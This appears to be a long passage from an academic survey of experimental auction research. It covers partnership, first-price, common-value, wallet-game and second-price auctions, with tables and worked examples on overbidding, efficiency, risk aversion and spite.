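Brown and Velez also compared each person's bids in the two roles. Bids had higher variance in the predicted role in 72 of 132 comparisons (55%) in the winner-bid auction and 71 of 118 (60%) in the loser-bid auction. They call these numbers of subjects, but only 86 and 78 people took part. The totals match if people who faced two pairs of values are counted twice. The combined result is significant at the 5% level if the comparisons are treated as independent, but repeated observations of the same person are not independent.

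A large variance is also an imperfect sign of randomization, because someone who started with high bids and gradually learned to bid less would show a large variance without randomizing. The evidence supports this prediction, but much less strongly than it supports the bias in payoffs.

### Efficiency in the three auctions

Across all sessions, the higher-value bidder got the item 76% of the time in the winner-bid auction, 72% in the average-bid auction and 66% in the loser-bid auction. In the table below, the second figure in each cell is the percentage of cases in which the price was also within the Nash range.

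| Net values | Session type | Winner-bid | Average-bid | Loser-bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 60 | 1 | 72 / 69 | 69 / 63 | 65 / 52 |
| 20 and 220 | 1 | 92 / 92 | 78 / 77 | 75 / 71 |
| 200 and 240 | 2 | 66 / 45 | 61 / 43 | 57 / 25 |
| 200 and 240 | 4 | 68 / 37 | 60 / 24 | 59 / 26 |
| 200 and 400 | 2 | 83 / 83 | 82 / 81 | 69 / 63 |
| 200 and 400 | 3 | 82 / 75 | 77 / 68 | 69 / 49 |

The efficiency ranking is the same in every row. The ranking for prices within the range has one exception, in the type 4 sessions, although Brown and Velez describe it as uniform too. No theory had predicted the order, so they use the first session type to form the hypothesis and test it only on the other three. All three would agree with it by chance one time in 216.

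In their regression, efficiency is 6.1 percentage points higher in the winner-bid auction than in the average-bid auction (standard error 2.4) and 5.4 points lower in the loser-bid auction (standard error 2.9). The second difference is significant only at the 10% level. The values of 200 and 240 have the highest efficiency in the regression but the lowest in the session averages, so the regression's value effects are probably mislabeled.

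The loss from an inefficient outcome depends on the owners' values. In the type 2 loser-bid session with values of 200 and 240, the wrong owner got the item 43% of the time, but the pairs still achieved about 93% of the possible net value because that owner valued it at 200. With values of 20 and 220, the wrong owner got the item in only 25% of the loser-bid auctions, but the pairs achieved about 78% of the possible net value, compared with 93% in the winner-bid auction.

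Oechssler and Roomets found that an average-bid auction gave the asset to the higher-value partner in at most two thirds of cases, although errors in measuring values would make some correct allocations look wrong. Brown and Velez's subjects had known values and much more practice, but more than a quarter of the items in their average-bid auctions went to the wrong owner.

### Simulated efficiency with noisy bidders

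Brown and Velez also calculated the efficiency of a logit QRE in which both owners respond to payoffs with the same sensitivity λ. They did this for the two settings that have a surplus of 20 in the first half of a session. The percentages of efficient outcomes are:

| λ | 20 and 60: winner-bid, average-bid, loser-bid | 200 and 240: winner-bid, average-bid, loser-bid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
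| 0.04 | 63, 62, 61 | 62, 62, 61 |
| 0.1 | 77, 77, 71 | 72, 76, 70 |
| 0.3 | 92, 94, 84 | 85, 94, 83 |

Efficiency rises with λ in all three auctions, and the loser-bid auction is the least efficient at every λ. The ranking of the other two depends on the values and λ. With values of 20 and 60, the winner-bid auction is slightly more efficient than the average-bid auction until λ reaches about 0.14. With values of 200 and 240, the average-bid auction becomes the more efficient of the two at a very low λ and remains so as λ rises.

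For the values of 20 and 60, a single λ of about 0.065 fits the data quite well. It predicts efficiencies of roughly 70%, 69% and 66%, and the subjects achieved 72%, 69% and 65%. No single λ fits the type 2 sessions with values of 200 and 240. Matching each auction separately requires a λ of about 0.06 for the winner-bid auction, 0.035 for the average-bid auction and 0.025 for the loser-bid auction.

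Brown and Velez suggest that people understood the winner-bid auction best, perhaps because they already knew ordinary first-price auctions. The estimated responses to payoffs only partly support this explanation. They were clearly weaker in the loser-bid auction, which fits its low efficiency, but almost the same in the winner-bid and average-bid auctions. If people were equally sensitive to payoffs in those two auctions, the average-bid auction should have been at least as efficient as the winner-bid auction with values of 200 and 240. The winner-bid auction's higher efficiency there could come from familiarity that the payoff coefficient doesn't capture, or from differences between the groups of people in the sessions.

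### Equity against efficiency

An arbitrator choosing between the winner-bid and average-bid auctions faces a trade-off between the pair's combined payoff and the lower-value bidder's payoff. On the standardized scale, the combined payoff was 0.528 in the winner-bid auction and 0.435 in the average-bid auction. The higher-value bidder earned 0.191 more in the winner-bid auction, while the lower-value bidder earned 0.098 less.

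This trade-off varied between settings. With values of 20 and 220, the winner-bid auction was 14 percentage points more efficient, but its gap between the two bidders' payoffs was 0.488, compared with 0.064 in the average-bid auction. In the type 2 sessions with values of 200 and 400, the two auctions were almost equally efficient, and the payoff gap was 0.220 in favor of the higher-value bidder under one rule and 0.214 in favor of the lower-value bidder under the other. An arbitrator who picks the average-bid auction avoids a bias in a known direction, but a particular pair of bidders may still get an uneven split.

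Brown and Velez conclude that an arbitrator choosing among the three auctions is "unambiguously better off" without the loser-bid auction, which had the lowest combined payoff and, in efficient outcomes, the most uneven split. This conclusion holds for an arbitrator who cares about the total payoff or an even split, but it is too strong for one who wants to help the lower-value owner, because that owner earned more under the loser-bid rule than under the other two.

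They also wonder whether a better explanation of the average-bid auction could raise its efficiency and remove the need to choose. In their simulations, the average-bid auction overtakes the winner-bid auction when bidders are sensitive enough to payoffs, and it reaches 94% efficiency at a λ of 0.3. The subjects' estimated sensitivity was about 0.07 at the end of 40 periods, so clearer instructions would have to make them about four times as sensitive to reach 94%.

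## Payoff tracking in first-price and common-value auctions

Economists have far more data on auctions with an outside seller than on partnership auctions. The best-known finding from auctions with an outside seller seems at first to show that bids don't track expected payoffs. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, while the losers get nothing. When bidders know only their own values, they usually bid more in the laboratory than would maximize their expected earnings. Coppinger, Smith and Titus first reported this in 1980, according to *Individual Behavior of First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Neugebauer and Selten, 2002), and many later experiments found the same.

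### What an overbid costs

Suppose two risk-neutral bidders have independent values, with every amount from $0 to $10 equally likely. If one of them always bids half their value, their bids are spread evenly from $0 to $5, and a rival bid of *b* (up to $5) wins with probability *b*/5. A rival with value *v* then has an expected payoff of

(*v* − *b*) × *b*/5.

The expected payoff is highest at *b* = *v*/2. Bidding half the value is therefore the best reply to a bidder who does the same, so both doing so is a Nash equilibrium. With *N* bidders, the equilibrium bid is (*N* − 1)/*N* of the value.

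A bid that is *d* dollars too high or too low costs only *d*²/5. For a bidder with a value of $6, the payoffs are:

| Bid | Chance of winning | Expected payoff | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 50% | $1.75 | $0.05 |
| $3.00 | 60% | $1.80 | none |
| $3.50 | 70% | $1.75 | $0.05 |
| $4.00 | 80% | $1.60 | $0.20 |
| $5.00 | 100% | $1.00 | $0.80 |

Overbidding by a sixth costs less than 3% of the best payoff. With more competitors, a bidder with a middling value has even less to lose. If there are four bidders and the other three bid their equilibrium amounts, someone with a value of $5 should bid $3.75, but bidding nothing would only reduce their average earnings from 16 cents to zero.

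### The flat-payoff debate

Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, used this flatness to defend the simple equilibrium models. Experimenters had measured how far bids were from predictions, but he thought it more natural to measure the expected payoff subjects gave up. By that standard, he found the evidence too weak to reject the models.

He mainly criticized the work of James Cox, Vernon Smith and James Walker, who had proposed a model with risk-averse bidders. In this model, the utility of earning *x* is *x* to the power *r*, where *r* is 1 for a risk-neutral bidder and lower for a more risk-averse one. With *N* bidders, the equilibrium bid is (*N* − 1)/(*N* − 1 + *r*) of the bidder's value, apart from a correction at the highest values. Risk-averse bidders bid more to reduce the risk of earning nothing. With two bidders and *r* = 0.5, for example, each bids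 two thirds of their value, compared with half if they were risk-neutral.

Cox, Smith and Walker (1992), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, replied that differences in expected utility have no natural unit. Multiplying a utility function by any positive number doesn't change a person's choices, so an analyst can make a loss of utility look as small as they like. This is a problem for any claim that a loss is negligible, but not for weak payoff monotonicity, which depends only on the order of the payoffs.

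They also objected that Harrison reported only medians. A median bid has little chance of winning, so changing it hardly affects the bidder's earnings. They quote Daniel Friedman, another participant in the debate, who pointed out that by Harrison's reasoning even four subjects bidding at random between zero and their values would seem to make negligible mistakes. The four-bidder example above illustrates his point. The median doesn't reflect the rarer but much larger losses that occur at high values.

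Some of the total losses were large. In one series of experiments, subjects earned $22.48 per experiment on average, although risk-neutral bidding would have earned them $48.42. But this comparison seems to assume that all the subjects bid less, so it overstates what one bidder could gain by changing alone, which is the gain that matters for payoff tracking. Suppose both bidders in the two-bidder example bid two thirds of their values. Each earns 56 cents less per auction than if both bid half. If only one of them switched to half, which is still the best reply, that bidder would gain just 14 cents.

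Cox and his coauthors could answer the question of motivation more directly, because they had tripled subjects' earnings in some experiments. Smith and Walker later multiplied earnings by as much as 20. If people overbid because mistakes cost them little, making mistakes 20 times as costly should lower their bids. Instead, bids stayed above the risk-neutral level and rose slightly.

This result is hard to explain with a logit QRE that has risk-neutral bidders and a fixed λ. In that model, multiplying all payoffs by 20 has the same effect as multiplying λ by 20, so bids should have become much more concentrated around the risk-neutral best reply. The risk-averse model predicts no change in the best bid, because multiplying all earnings by 20 does not change the order of expected utilities.

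A third response, Merlo and Schotter's *Theory and misbehavior of first-price auctions* (1992), grew out of work on how subjects learn. In a later experiment, reported in *A Surprise-Quiz View of Learning in Economic Experiments*, Merlo and Schotter gave subjects an unexpected extra round and found that what the subjects had learned depended on how they were paid.

Flat payoffs seriously hinder anyone who learns by trial and error. In the two-bidder example, a bidder with a value of $6 earns either $3 or nothing by bidding $3, and either $2.50 or nothing by bidding $3.50. The bidder would have to try each bid about 11,000 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the 5-cent difference in average payoffs at the usual significance level. Someone who worked out the formula could find the best bid before the first auction.

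The debate ended with some agreement that studying payoffs was no more important than studying bids. Neugebauer and Selten report that even Harrison accepted this in 1992, but doubts remained about risk aversion as an explanation.

### Changing the cost of overbidding

Flat payoffs can explain why bids vary, but not why most are too high. In the table above, bidding 50 cents too low costs exactly as much as bidding 50 cents too high. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (*Quantal Response Equilibrium and Overbidding in Private-Value Auctions*, 2002) therefore ran two versions of a first-price auction in which the two errors had unequal costs, with overbidding costing less in one version than in the other.

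A small example shows how an experimenter can change these costs without changing the Nash bid. Two bidders each have one of six equally likely values. They bid in whole dollars, and a coin toss decides ties. Suppose a rival's six values lead to bids of $0, $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5. A bid of *k* dollars in this range then wins with probability (*k* + ½)/6. The best bid is $3 both for someone with a value of $6 and for someone with a value of $7, but their mistakes have different costs:

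| Bid | Expected payoff with a value of $6 | Expected payoff with a value of $7 |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $1.67 | $2.08 |
| $3 | $1.75 | $2.33 |
| $4 | $1.50 | $2.25 |

When a bidder's value is $6, bidding a dollar too much costs three times as much as bidding a dollar too little. When the value is $7, bidding a dollar too much costs a third as much as bidding a dollar too little. If people make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones, their mistakes should mostly be underbids when the value is $6 and overbids when it is $7.

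Goeree and colleagues found more overbidding in the version where overbidding cost less, as payoff tracking implies. This is better evidence than a correlation between bids and payoffs within one auction, because a rule of thumb that ignores the cost of mistakes, such as bidding 60% of one's value, could also produce that correlation.

But the subjects also overbid in the other version, which suggests that random errors don't fully explain the overbidding. Risk aversion can explain it in both versions. If utility is the square root of earnings and the rival still bids as before, the bidder with a value of $6 does best by bidding $4, while the bidder with a value of $7 finds $4 and $5 almost equally good. Both overbid, and the one who loses less by overbidding tends to overbid more.

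Goeree and colleagues estimated a QRE with two parameters, one for noise and one for risk aversion. Both were highly significant and had similar values in the two versions of the auction, and the model closely matched the average bids and the distribution of bids. The similar values matter because a flexible error model might fit either version on its own, but fitting both with the same parameters is harder.

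As in the partnership auctions, a cautious bid can look like a mistake to an analyst who measures payoffs in money. In the first table, a bidder with a value of $6 earns 20 cents less by bidding $4 than by bidding $3, so bidding $4 more often violates weak payoff monotonicity if payoffs are measured in money. If the bidder's utility is the square root of earnings, $4 is the better bid and there is no violation.

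### Risk, probability and the joy of winning

The same model fits just as well if bidders are risk-neutral but misjudge their chances of winning. Let *p* be the probability of winning and *x* the earnings from a win. A risk-averse bidder who maximizes *p*√*x* ranks all bids in the same order as a risk-neutral bidder who treats *p* as if it were *p*², because *p*√*x* is the square root of *p*²*x*. The two therefore bid the same, although the first responds correctly to true expected utility and the second responds to a mistaken belief. Goeree and colleagues found the two explanations essentially equivalent in their data.

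Goeree and colleagues also tried a model in which bidders enjoy winning for its own sake. It fit reasonably well, but significantly worse than risk aversion. A bidder who gets $2 worth of pleasure from winning acts as if the item were worth $2 more, so in the two-bidder example the best reply rises by $1 at every value up to $8. (At higher values it rises less, because a bid of $5 always wins.) By contrast, a risk-averse bidder with *r* = 0.5 and a value in the same range overbids in proportion to that value, by 50 cents at $3 and by $1 at $6.

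Cox and colleagues had already tested a model that included the joy of winning. People bid against computers, and the experimenters either added a fixed prize for winning or subtracted a fixed fee. Bids moved in the predicted direction in 35 of 45 cases. This shows that people respond to an added reward for winning, but not that they enjoy winning itself in an ordinary auction.

Brown and Velez observed underbidding in the winner-bid auction, which would also be hard to explain if bidders had a strong general desire to win. However, they gave the losing bidder a second item, which may have weakened that desire.

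One way to test risk aversion is to pay winners in lottery tickets for a fixed prize. Each extra ticket raises the chance of winning the prize by the same amount, so an expected-utility maximizer should care only about the average number of tickets, however cautious they are about money. Cox and colleagues report that half of the inexperienced subjects paid this way made bids not significantly different from risk-neutral ones, more than twice the share among those paid in money. The effect did not last when subjects came back. John Kagel and Alvin Roth took the lottery results as evidence against risk aversion. Cox and colleagues blamed the results on the payment method, which adds a lottery to an already uncertain auction.

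*Separating probability weighting and risk aversion in first-price auctions* (Haruvy, Heinrich and Walker, 2022) presents a way to distinguish risk aversion from the common tendency to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. Its 208 online subjects bid against a computer that drew its bid uniformly between 100 and a ceiling of 300, 400 or 500. Each subject faced the ceiling of 300 and one of the other two, with six item values from 226 to 500.

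Whatever the ceiling, a risk-neutral bidder should bid (*v* + 100)/2, which is never more than 300. A sufficiently cautious bidder with a high value would bid more than 300 against the high ceiling, but exactly 300 against the low one, because a bid of 300 is then certain to win. At some values, someone who misjudges probabilities in the usual way would bid less against the high ceiling than the low one.

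When the classification allows two exceptions in a person's six pairs of bids, 43 subjects fit risk aversion, 65 fit misjudged probabilities (21 fit both), and 19 bid the same under both ceilings. The other 102 still fit none of these patterns. In about 39% of all pairs, the subject bid less than 300 under the low ceiling and bid higher under the high one, which neither theory allows. Haruvy and colleagues suggest that the low ceiling may have acted as an anchor that pulled bids down.

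Harrison's argument would have been strong here, because 100 points were worth 10 cents and the experimenters paid for only one of a subject's 12 auction decisions. With a value of 500 and a ceiling of 500, bidding 350 instead of 300 cost 6.25 points on average, or about a twentieth of a cent after allowing for the chance that the decision would be paid.

The two explanations can also work together. *Overbidding in Independant Private-Values Auctions and Misperception of Probabilities* concludes that risk aversion plays a smaller role than economists had thought, and that a standard auction model with both risk aversion and misperceived probabilities is consistent with its experimental results. Bidders who misjudge their chances may still track expected payoffs as they see them, but an experimenter who calculates payoffs from the actual distribution of bids, as Brown and Velez did, would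 count some of these bidders' choices as mistakes.

### Overbidding that depends on feedback

Neugebauer and Selten removed uncertainty about the opponents' strategies. Each of their 174 subjects bid in 100 auctions against two to eight computerized rivals and always valued the item at 100. The subjects knew that each rival's bid was equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100, so they could have calculated the expected payoff of every bid.

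Besides the number of rivals, the experiment varied what subjects learned after an auction. One group learned only whether they had won. A second also saw the highest rival bid when they lost, which is the usual feedback in first-price experiments. A third always saw the highest rival bid. Of the subjects who saw the highest rival bid only when they lost, 75% bid more than the risk-neutral amount on average, compared with 41% of those who learned only whether they had won and 48% of those who always saw the highest rival bid.

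Risk aversion cannot explain this difference unless the feedback changed people's attitudes to risk. The overbidding also developed over time. In the first auction, only 22% of all subjects bid too much and 75% bid too little, with no significant difference between the groups.

Neugebauer and Selten attribute the upward drift to what subjects could see. A subject who bid 80 and lost to 84 knew that 85 would have won, but a subject who won with 80 did not know whether 60 would have been enough. Losing therefore gave subjects a clearer reason to raise their bids than winning gave them to lower their bids. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok (2006) give a related explanation in *Regret in auctions*, based on bidders' regret after an auction.

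With four computerized rivals, the best bid was 80 and the average bid in the usual-feedback group was 85.8. A constant bid of 85.8 would have earned about 6% less than the maximum, or roughly 60 US cents less over all 100 auctions. When payoffs change this little with the bid, a minor detail of the feedback can determine the average bid, even though subjects have all the information they need to find the best one.

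### The maximum-value auction

In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only partial information about its value. Winning is often bad news about that value, because it suggests that the other bidders had less favorable information. Bidders who ignore this pay too much, which economists call the winner's curse.

Ivanov, Levin and Niederle (2010) studied an auction with two bidders. Each bidder receives a private number from 0 to 10, called a signal, and the item is worth the higher of the two signals. The higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each bids their own signal.

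This Nash equilibrium is extremely fragile. Suppose you have a signal of 3 and your opponent bids their signal. If their signal is 8, bidding a million dollars wins you an item worth 8 at a price of 8, so you gain nothing. If their signal is 2, you pay 2 for an item worth 3, just as you would with a bid of 3. Every bid of 3 or more therefore has the same expected payoff, and bidding too high loses you money only if your opponent also bids too high.

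Ivanov and his coauthors tested whether overbidding came from mistaken beliefs about other people. Their subjects first made one bid for each of the 11 possible signals, with no feedback. Each subject then unexpectedly had to bid for all 11 signals again, against a computer that repeated the subject's own earlier bids. Overbidders who had misjudged other people now knew exactly how their opponent would bid, so many of them should have bid less.

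The median bid among the 108 subjects was 7 in both parts of the experiment, although someone who always bid their signal would have a median of 5. More than a quarter of the subjects bid $100 or more at least once for an item worth at most $10, and some bid the maximum of $1,000,000. Ivanov and his coauthors concluded that mistaken beliefs about others could not explain the overbidding.

Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016), in *Quantal response and nonequilibrium beliefs explain overbidding in maximum-value auctions*, repeated the experiment with 46 students at the California Institute of Technology. Bidding was much less extreme, with medians of 5.1 and 6.0 in the two parts. For signals below 5, the median bid was between about 3 and 5 and hardly rose with the signal. For higher signals, it stayed slightly above the signal.

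Two kinds of reasoning lead to overbidding with low signals. Suppose again that your signal is 3. If the other person bids at random, you learn nothing about their signal from winning, so the item is worth 5.55 on average and bidding that much is the correct response. You would also bid 5.55 if the other person's bids did depend on their signal but you failed to notice. Game theorists call such beliefs cursed, and they would make you wrong about your expected payoff.

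Camerer and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by estimating several models. The basic QRE assumes correct beliefs. Another version adds cursed beliefs, and a third uses level-k reasoning, in which level-1 bidders believe that others bid at random, level-2 bidders believe that others are at level 1, and so on. The table shows how well each model fits the first set of bids, on a scale from 0 (no better than random bidding) to 1 (an exact match to the observed frequencies).

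| Beliefs | Everyone equally sensitive to payoffs | Sensitivity varies between people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (QRE) | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Cursed | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Level-k | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Allowing people to differ in their sensitivity to payoffs improves the fit a great deal, while adding cursed beliefs improves it little. The case for level-k beliefs is stronger than it looks from the right-hand column, because the models there need a separate parameter for each of the 46 people, who made only 11 bids each in this part. Level-k with equal sensitivity is the best model by the stricter of two standard criteria that penalize extra parameters.

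The assumed beliefs also affect how careless bidders appear. With correct beliefs, the estimated λ is 3.59, so a bid worth 0.2 experimental dollars more than another is about twice as likely. With level-k beliefs, λ is 12.93 and the better bid is about 13 times as likely. The same choices can be read as a weak response to true payoffs or a much stronger response to payoffs expected under mistaken beliefs.

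The models were also used to predict the second set of bids from the first. The QRE with individual sensitivities predicted far better than a model of nearly perfect best replies for 36 of the 46 subjects. It also did better for 93 of the 108 subjects in the original experiment. Camerer and colleagues argue that the QRE explains why people did not bid less against themselves. Those who had made wild bids were insensitive to payoffs and remained so, while those who had bid their signals faced an opponent against whom overbidding did not reduce their payoffs.

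This weakens the case against mistaken beliefs, but it is not strong evidence that people track payoffs. When Camerer and colleagues fitted a single λ to the original subjects, the estimate was exactly zero, meaning no response to payoffs. Only a model with large differences between people could fit those data. Large overbids may also have cost less than the models assume, because both experiments guaranteed the show-up fee, so a subject who was already losing money overall could lose nothing more.

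Camerer and colleagues report that Costa-Gomes and Shimoji (2015) criticized the original conclusion on other grounds, pointing out that bidding against a known computer program is a single-person decision problem, so level-k theory makes no prediction about it. Costa-Gomes and Shimoji also found that overbidders, defined more broadly, clearly overbid in the second part for only four of the 11 signals.

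### The same payoffs with a different source of uncertainty

In *The Common-Probability Auction Puzzle*, Ngangoué and Schotter (2022) compared the usual common-value auction with one in which bidders are uncertain about a probability instead of a value. For instance, bidders might know that a lottery ticket pays $100 if it wins but have only partial information about its chance of winning. The two auctions are strategically equivalent, so they should have the same equilibrium strategies.

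Subjects overbid substantially in the common-value auction, where the value was uncertain, but their bids were consistent with Nash equilibrium when the probability was uncertain. Risk-neutral payoffs and a general joy of winning cannot explain this difference, because both should affect the two auctions equally. Ngangoué and Schotter attribute it to how people estimate what the item is worth. The overbidding in the common-value auction therefore seems to come mainly from the payoffs people perceive.

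### The wallet game

In the wallet game, two people each know how much is in their own wallet and bid for the combined contents of both. In *An experimental study of a continuous Japanese-English auction for the wallet game* (Georgalos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2025), 48 subjects played it for 20 rounds with changing partners. Each wallet held 30 or 80 tokens with equal probability. The price rose one token at a time until one person dropped out, and the other bought both wallets at that price.

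In equilibrium, each bidder stays in until the price reaches 60 or 160, twice the amount in their own wallet. A simpler rule, the expected-value rule, is to stay in until the price reaches 85 or 135, the bidder's own amount plus the other wallet's average of 55. A bidder who uses this rule ignores what they could infer about the other wallet from the opponent's decision to stay or leave. The table compares both rules with the actual prices.

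| Wallets | Auctions | Combined value | Equilibrium price | Expected-value price | Average price | Winner lost money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 | 116 | 60 | 60 | 85 | 82 | 84% |
| 30 and 80 | 236 | 110 | 60 | 85 | 94 | 18% |
| 80 and 80 | 128 | 160 | 160 | 135 | 135 | 6% |

When the two wallets held the same amount, average prices were close to those predicted by the expected-value rule. Subjects with 30 tokens stayed in too long, and those with 80 often left too early. A general taste for winning would not explain why subjects left too early.

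The expected-value rule is also a poor reply to an opponent who follows it, dropping out at 85 with 30 tokens and at 135 with 80. If you have 30 tokens, you lose 25 by beating either type, because you pay 85 for 60 tokens or 135 for 110, so you should drop out before 85. If you have 80 tokens, you gain 25 by beating either type, so you should stay in beyond 135. The equilibrium strategy of dropping out at 60 with 30 tokens and at 160 with 80 is therefore a best reply to the expected-value rule too. Someone who follows the expected-value rule instead earns 6.25 fewer tokens per round on average with either wallet, assuming a coin toss decides ties.

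Georgalos and colleagues argue that their subjects appeared to bid the expected value, but their evidence on individuals is mixed. The median subject's behavior was consistent with equilibrium in 10 of 20 auctions and with the expected-value rule in 9.5. These counts overstate consistency, because a winner counted as consistent with a rule whenever the price was no more than one token above that rule's limit. In the auctions a subject lost, the median share consistent with equilibrium was only 21%, and the median share consistent with the expected-value rule was only 12%.

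A regression on the losers' exit prices fits the expected-value rule better. With 30 tokens, losers left at around 81 to 84, close to the rule's 85. Having 80 tokens instead of 30 raised the exit price by about 26 at the start and by about 55 after 20 rounds, while the rule implies 50 and equilibrium implies 100. These estimates probably understate how long people were prepared to stay, because the auction ends when the first person drops out and the winner's limit is never observed. Subjects with 80 tokens generally lost only when they left unusually early.

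*Experimental evidence on English auctions* (Gonçalves and Hey, 2007) had also reported overbidding and the winner's curse in a common-value auction with a rising price. In the newer experiment, subjects saw the combined value and their own earnings after every round, yet average prices showed no clear trend. Losses seemed to become more common, although the share of choices consistent with the expected-value rule fell from 50% in the first five rounds to 43% in the last five. The share consistent with equilibrium rose only from 49% to 52%, so most of those who stopped following the expected-value rule did not switch to the better equilibrium rule.

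## Dominated bids in second-price auctions

An overbid in a first-price or common-value auction is hard to interpret, because it may be the best choice given the bidder's caution or mistaken beliefs. A second-price auction with private values is a cleaner test. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, the losers get nothing, and each bidder knows what the item is worth to them. Bidding exactly that amount is best whatever the others do and whatever the bidder's attitude to risk.

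### Why bidding one's value is dominant

Suppose that the item is worth 60 to you. The table shows what three bids would earn.

| Highest rival bid | You bid 50 | You bid 60 | You bid 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 55 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 65 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If an item is worth 60 to you, raising your bid from 60 to 70 matters only if the highest rival bid is between those amounts, and then you pay more than the item is worth to you. Lowering your bid to 50 matters only if it makes you miss a profitable purchase. Bidding 60 therefore weakly dominates every other bid.

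The same reasoning ranks bids on the same side of your value. A bid of 65 is never worse than 70, and 55 is never worse than 50. Weak payoff monotonicity therefore requires that bids never become more common as they get further from your value in either direction.

Bidding one's value is not the only Nash equilibrium. Suppose two bidders have known values of 80 and 60. If the first bids 80 and the second bids 0, neither can gain by changing their bid, and the seller receives nothing. It is also an equilibrium for the second to bid 100 and the first to bid 0. The item then goes to the bidder who values it less, because the first would have to pay 100 to get it. Both equilibria rely on weakly dominated bids. If a refinement rules out such bids, both bidders bid their values and the price is 60.

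### Overbidding when rivals' values are unknown

Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, compared three price rules. Their subjects were business and economics students at the University of Houston, who bid in groups of five or ten. In each period, the subjects received new private values, with every amount from $0 to $28.30 equally likely. The winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid, depending on the auction. The third-price rule exists only in laboratories, and it is useful there because its equilibrium bids are above the bidders' values. With five bidders, the bids compared with values as follows:

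| Price rule | Below value | Within 5 cents of value | Above value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 92.1% | 7.5% | 0.4% |
| Second-price | 5.7% | 27.0% | 67.2% |
| Third-price | 4.2% | 6.1% | 89.8% |

Subjects clearly responded to the price rule, but two thirds of the second-price bids were too high. With ten bidders, 57.9% were too high and 32.5% were within 5 cents of the bidder's value.

In the second-price auctions, subjects bid roughly a dollar above their values, whether those values were low or high. This mistake costs little. Someone with a value of $20 and four truthful rivals can expect to earn about $1.00 per auction, and bidding a dollar too much reduces this by about 3 cents.

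Kagel and Levin argue that the dominant strategy is not obvious and that bidders learn little about it from the auction. A bidder may think that a higher bid improves their chance of winning at little cost, and most wins seem to confirm this, since winners lost money only about a quarter of the time. Only two of the 21 subjects bid truthfully in at least the last five periods, and losing money did not make people switch to truthful bidding.

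People learn faster in an English auction, where the price rises until one bidder is left, than in a second-price auction. They bid too much for a few periods and then start to drop out at their values. A bidder who stays in past their value and wins an English auction always loses money, so the mistake is much easier to notice. Kagel and Levin point out that an earlier finding that bids in second-price auctions converge to bidders' values came from experiments that prohibited bids above value.

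### When bidders learn their rivals' values

Information about rivals should not change the bid of a bidder with a dominant strategy. Andreoni, Che and Kim (2007), in *Asymmetric information about rivals' types in standard auctions*, tested this with 40 students in two second-price sessions of 30 rounds. In every round, the experimenters divided the students at random into groups of four and gave each student a value from 0 to 100 tokens, with each token worth 8 cents.

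Each group then bid three times with the same values. In the first auction, the students knew only their own values. In the second, the group was split into two pairs, and each student also knew their partner's value. In the third, they knew all four values. They saw no results until they had finished all three auctions, so they could not learn about their rivals from earlier bids in the round.

| | Own value only | One rival's value known | All values known |
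|---|---|---|---|
| Bids within one token of value | 77.3% | 66.4% | 58.4% |
| Same, last ten rounds | 85.5% | 72.3% | 62.5% |
| Underbids | 8.8% | 11.9% | 16.5% |
| Overbids | 14.5% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Average price in tokens | 56.3 | 58.6 | 60.7 |
| Item went to the wrong bidder | 9.6% | 11.9% | 14.5% |
| Winner's value relative to the highest value | 97.9% | 96.6% | 95.3% |

(The published shares in the first column add up to slightly more than 100%.) If everyone had bid their value, the average price would have been 56.5 in all three conditions. Instead, information about rivals made truthful bidding less common, raised the price and made the allocation slightly less efficient.

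The underbids look like beginners' mistakes. In the last ten rounds, they fell to 2.5%, 5.5% and 12.3% of bids in the three conditions. Overbids hardly declined and still made up 12.0%, 22.0% and 25.3%.

The increase in overbidding came mainly from people who learned that they were likely to lose. The lower-value members of each pair overbid 13.8% of the time before they knew their partner's value and 31.6% of the time afterward, while overbidding by the higher-value members fell from 14.2% to 11.9%. When students with the higher value in their pair then found out that someone in the other pair had a still higher one, their rate of overbidding rose from 10.2% to 28.5%.

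These comparisons are fairly convincing because they hold people and values fixed. But the three auctions always ran in the same order, so some of the change could come from bidding a second and third time. There were also only two sessions, too few for a statistical test that treats each session as one observation.

### Spite and the bid just below the winner's

A losing bidder in a second-price auction gains no money by raising the price, unlike a losing co-owner in a partnership auction. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that some losers raised the price out of spite, to reduce the winner's profit.

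Suppose a bidder with a value of 60 knows that the leader, the person with the highest value, has a value of 80 and will probably bid it. If the other two bids are lower, bidding 60 leaves the leader a profit of 20, while bidding 79 leaves a profit of 1. The bidder earns nothing either way, so even a slight dislike of the leader's profit makes 79 the better choice. But the leader might bid only 75, and the spiteful bidder would then buy the item and lose 15. A bidder who doesn't know the leader's value can't reliably bid just below it and faces a larger risk.

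The students' bids fit this account. Of the overbids by the lower-value bidder in a pair, or by the second-highest bidder in a group with known values, 19% were exactly one token below the leader's value and 17% were two to five tokens below it. Only 10% were above it, so a desire to win cannot explain most of the overbidding. In a questionnaire after the experiment, 24 of the 40 students said they had overbid, and half of them, unprompted, gave reducing the winner's earnings as a reason.

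Participants differed greatly. Eight of the 40 never overbid in this position, while one student overbid 70% of the time. Of that student's overbids, 94% were exactly one token below the leader's value.

The concentration of bids just below the leader's value violates weak payoff monotonicity. If a bidder's value is 60 and the leader's is 80, every bid from 61 to 78 is at least as good as 79, so each should be at least as common as 79. But the bid one token below the leader's value was more than four times as common as the average of the next four bids down. A bidder's value would sometimes be too close to the leader's to leave room for those lower overbids, but only in a minority of auctions, because values were random from 0 to 100.

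As with risk aversion in first-price auctions, the violation exists only if payoffs are measured in money. But if payoffs also included spite, bidding one's value would no longer be a dominant strategy, and an analyst would need to know how spiteful people were before working out the equilibria.

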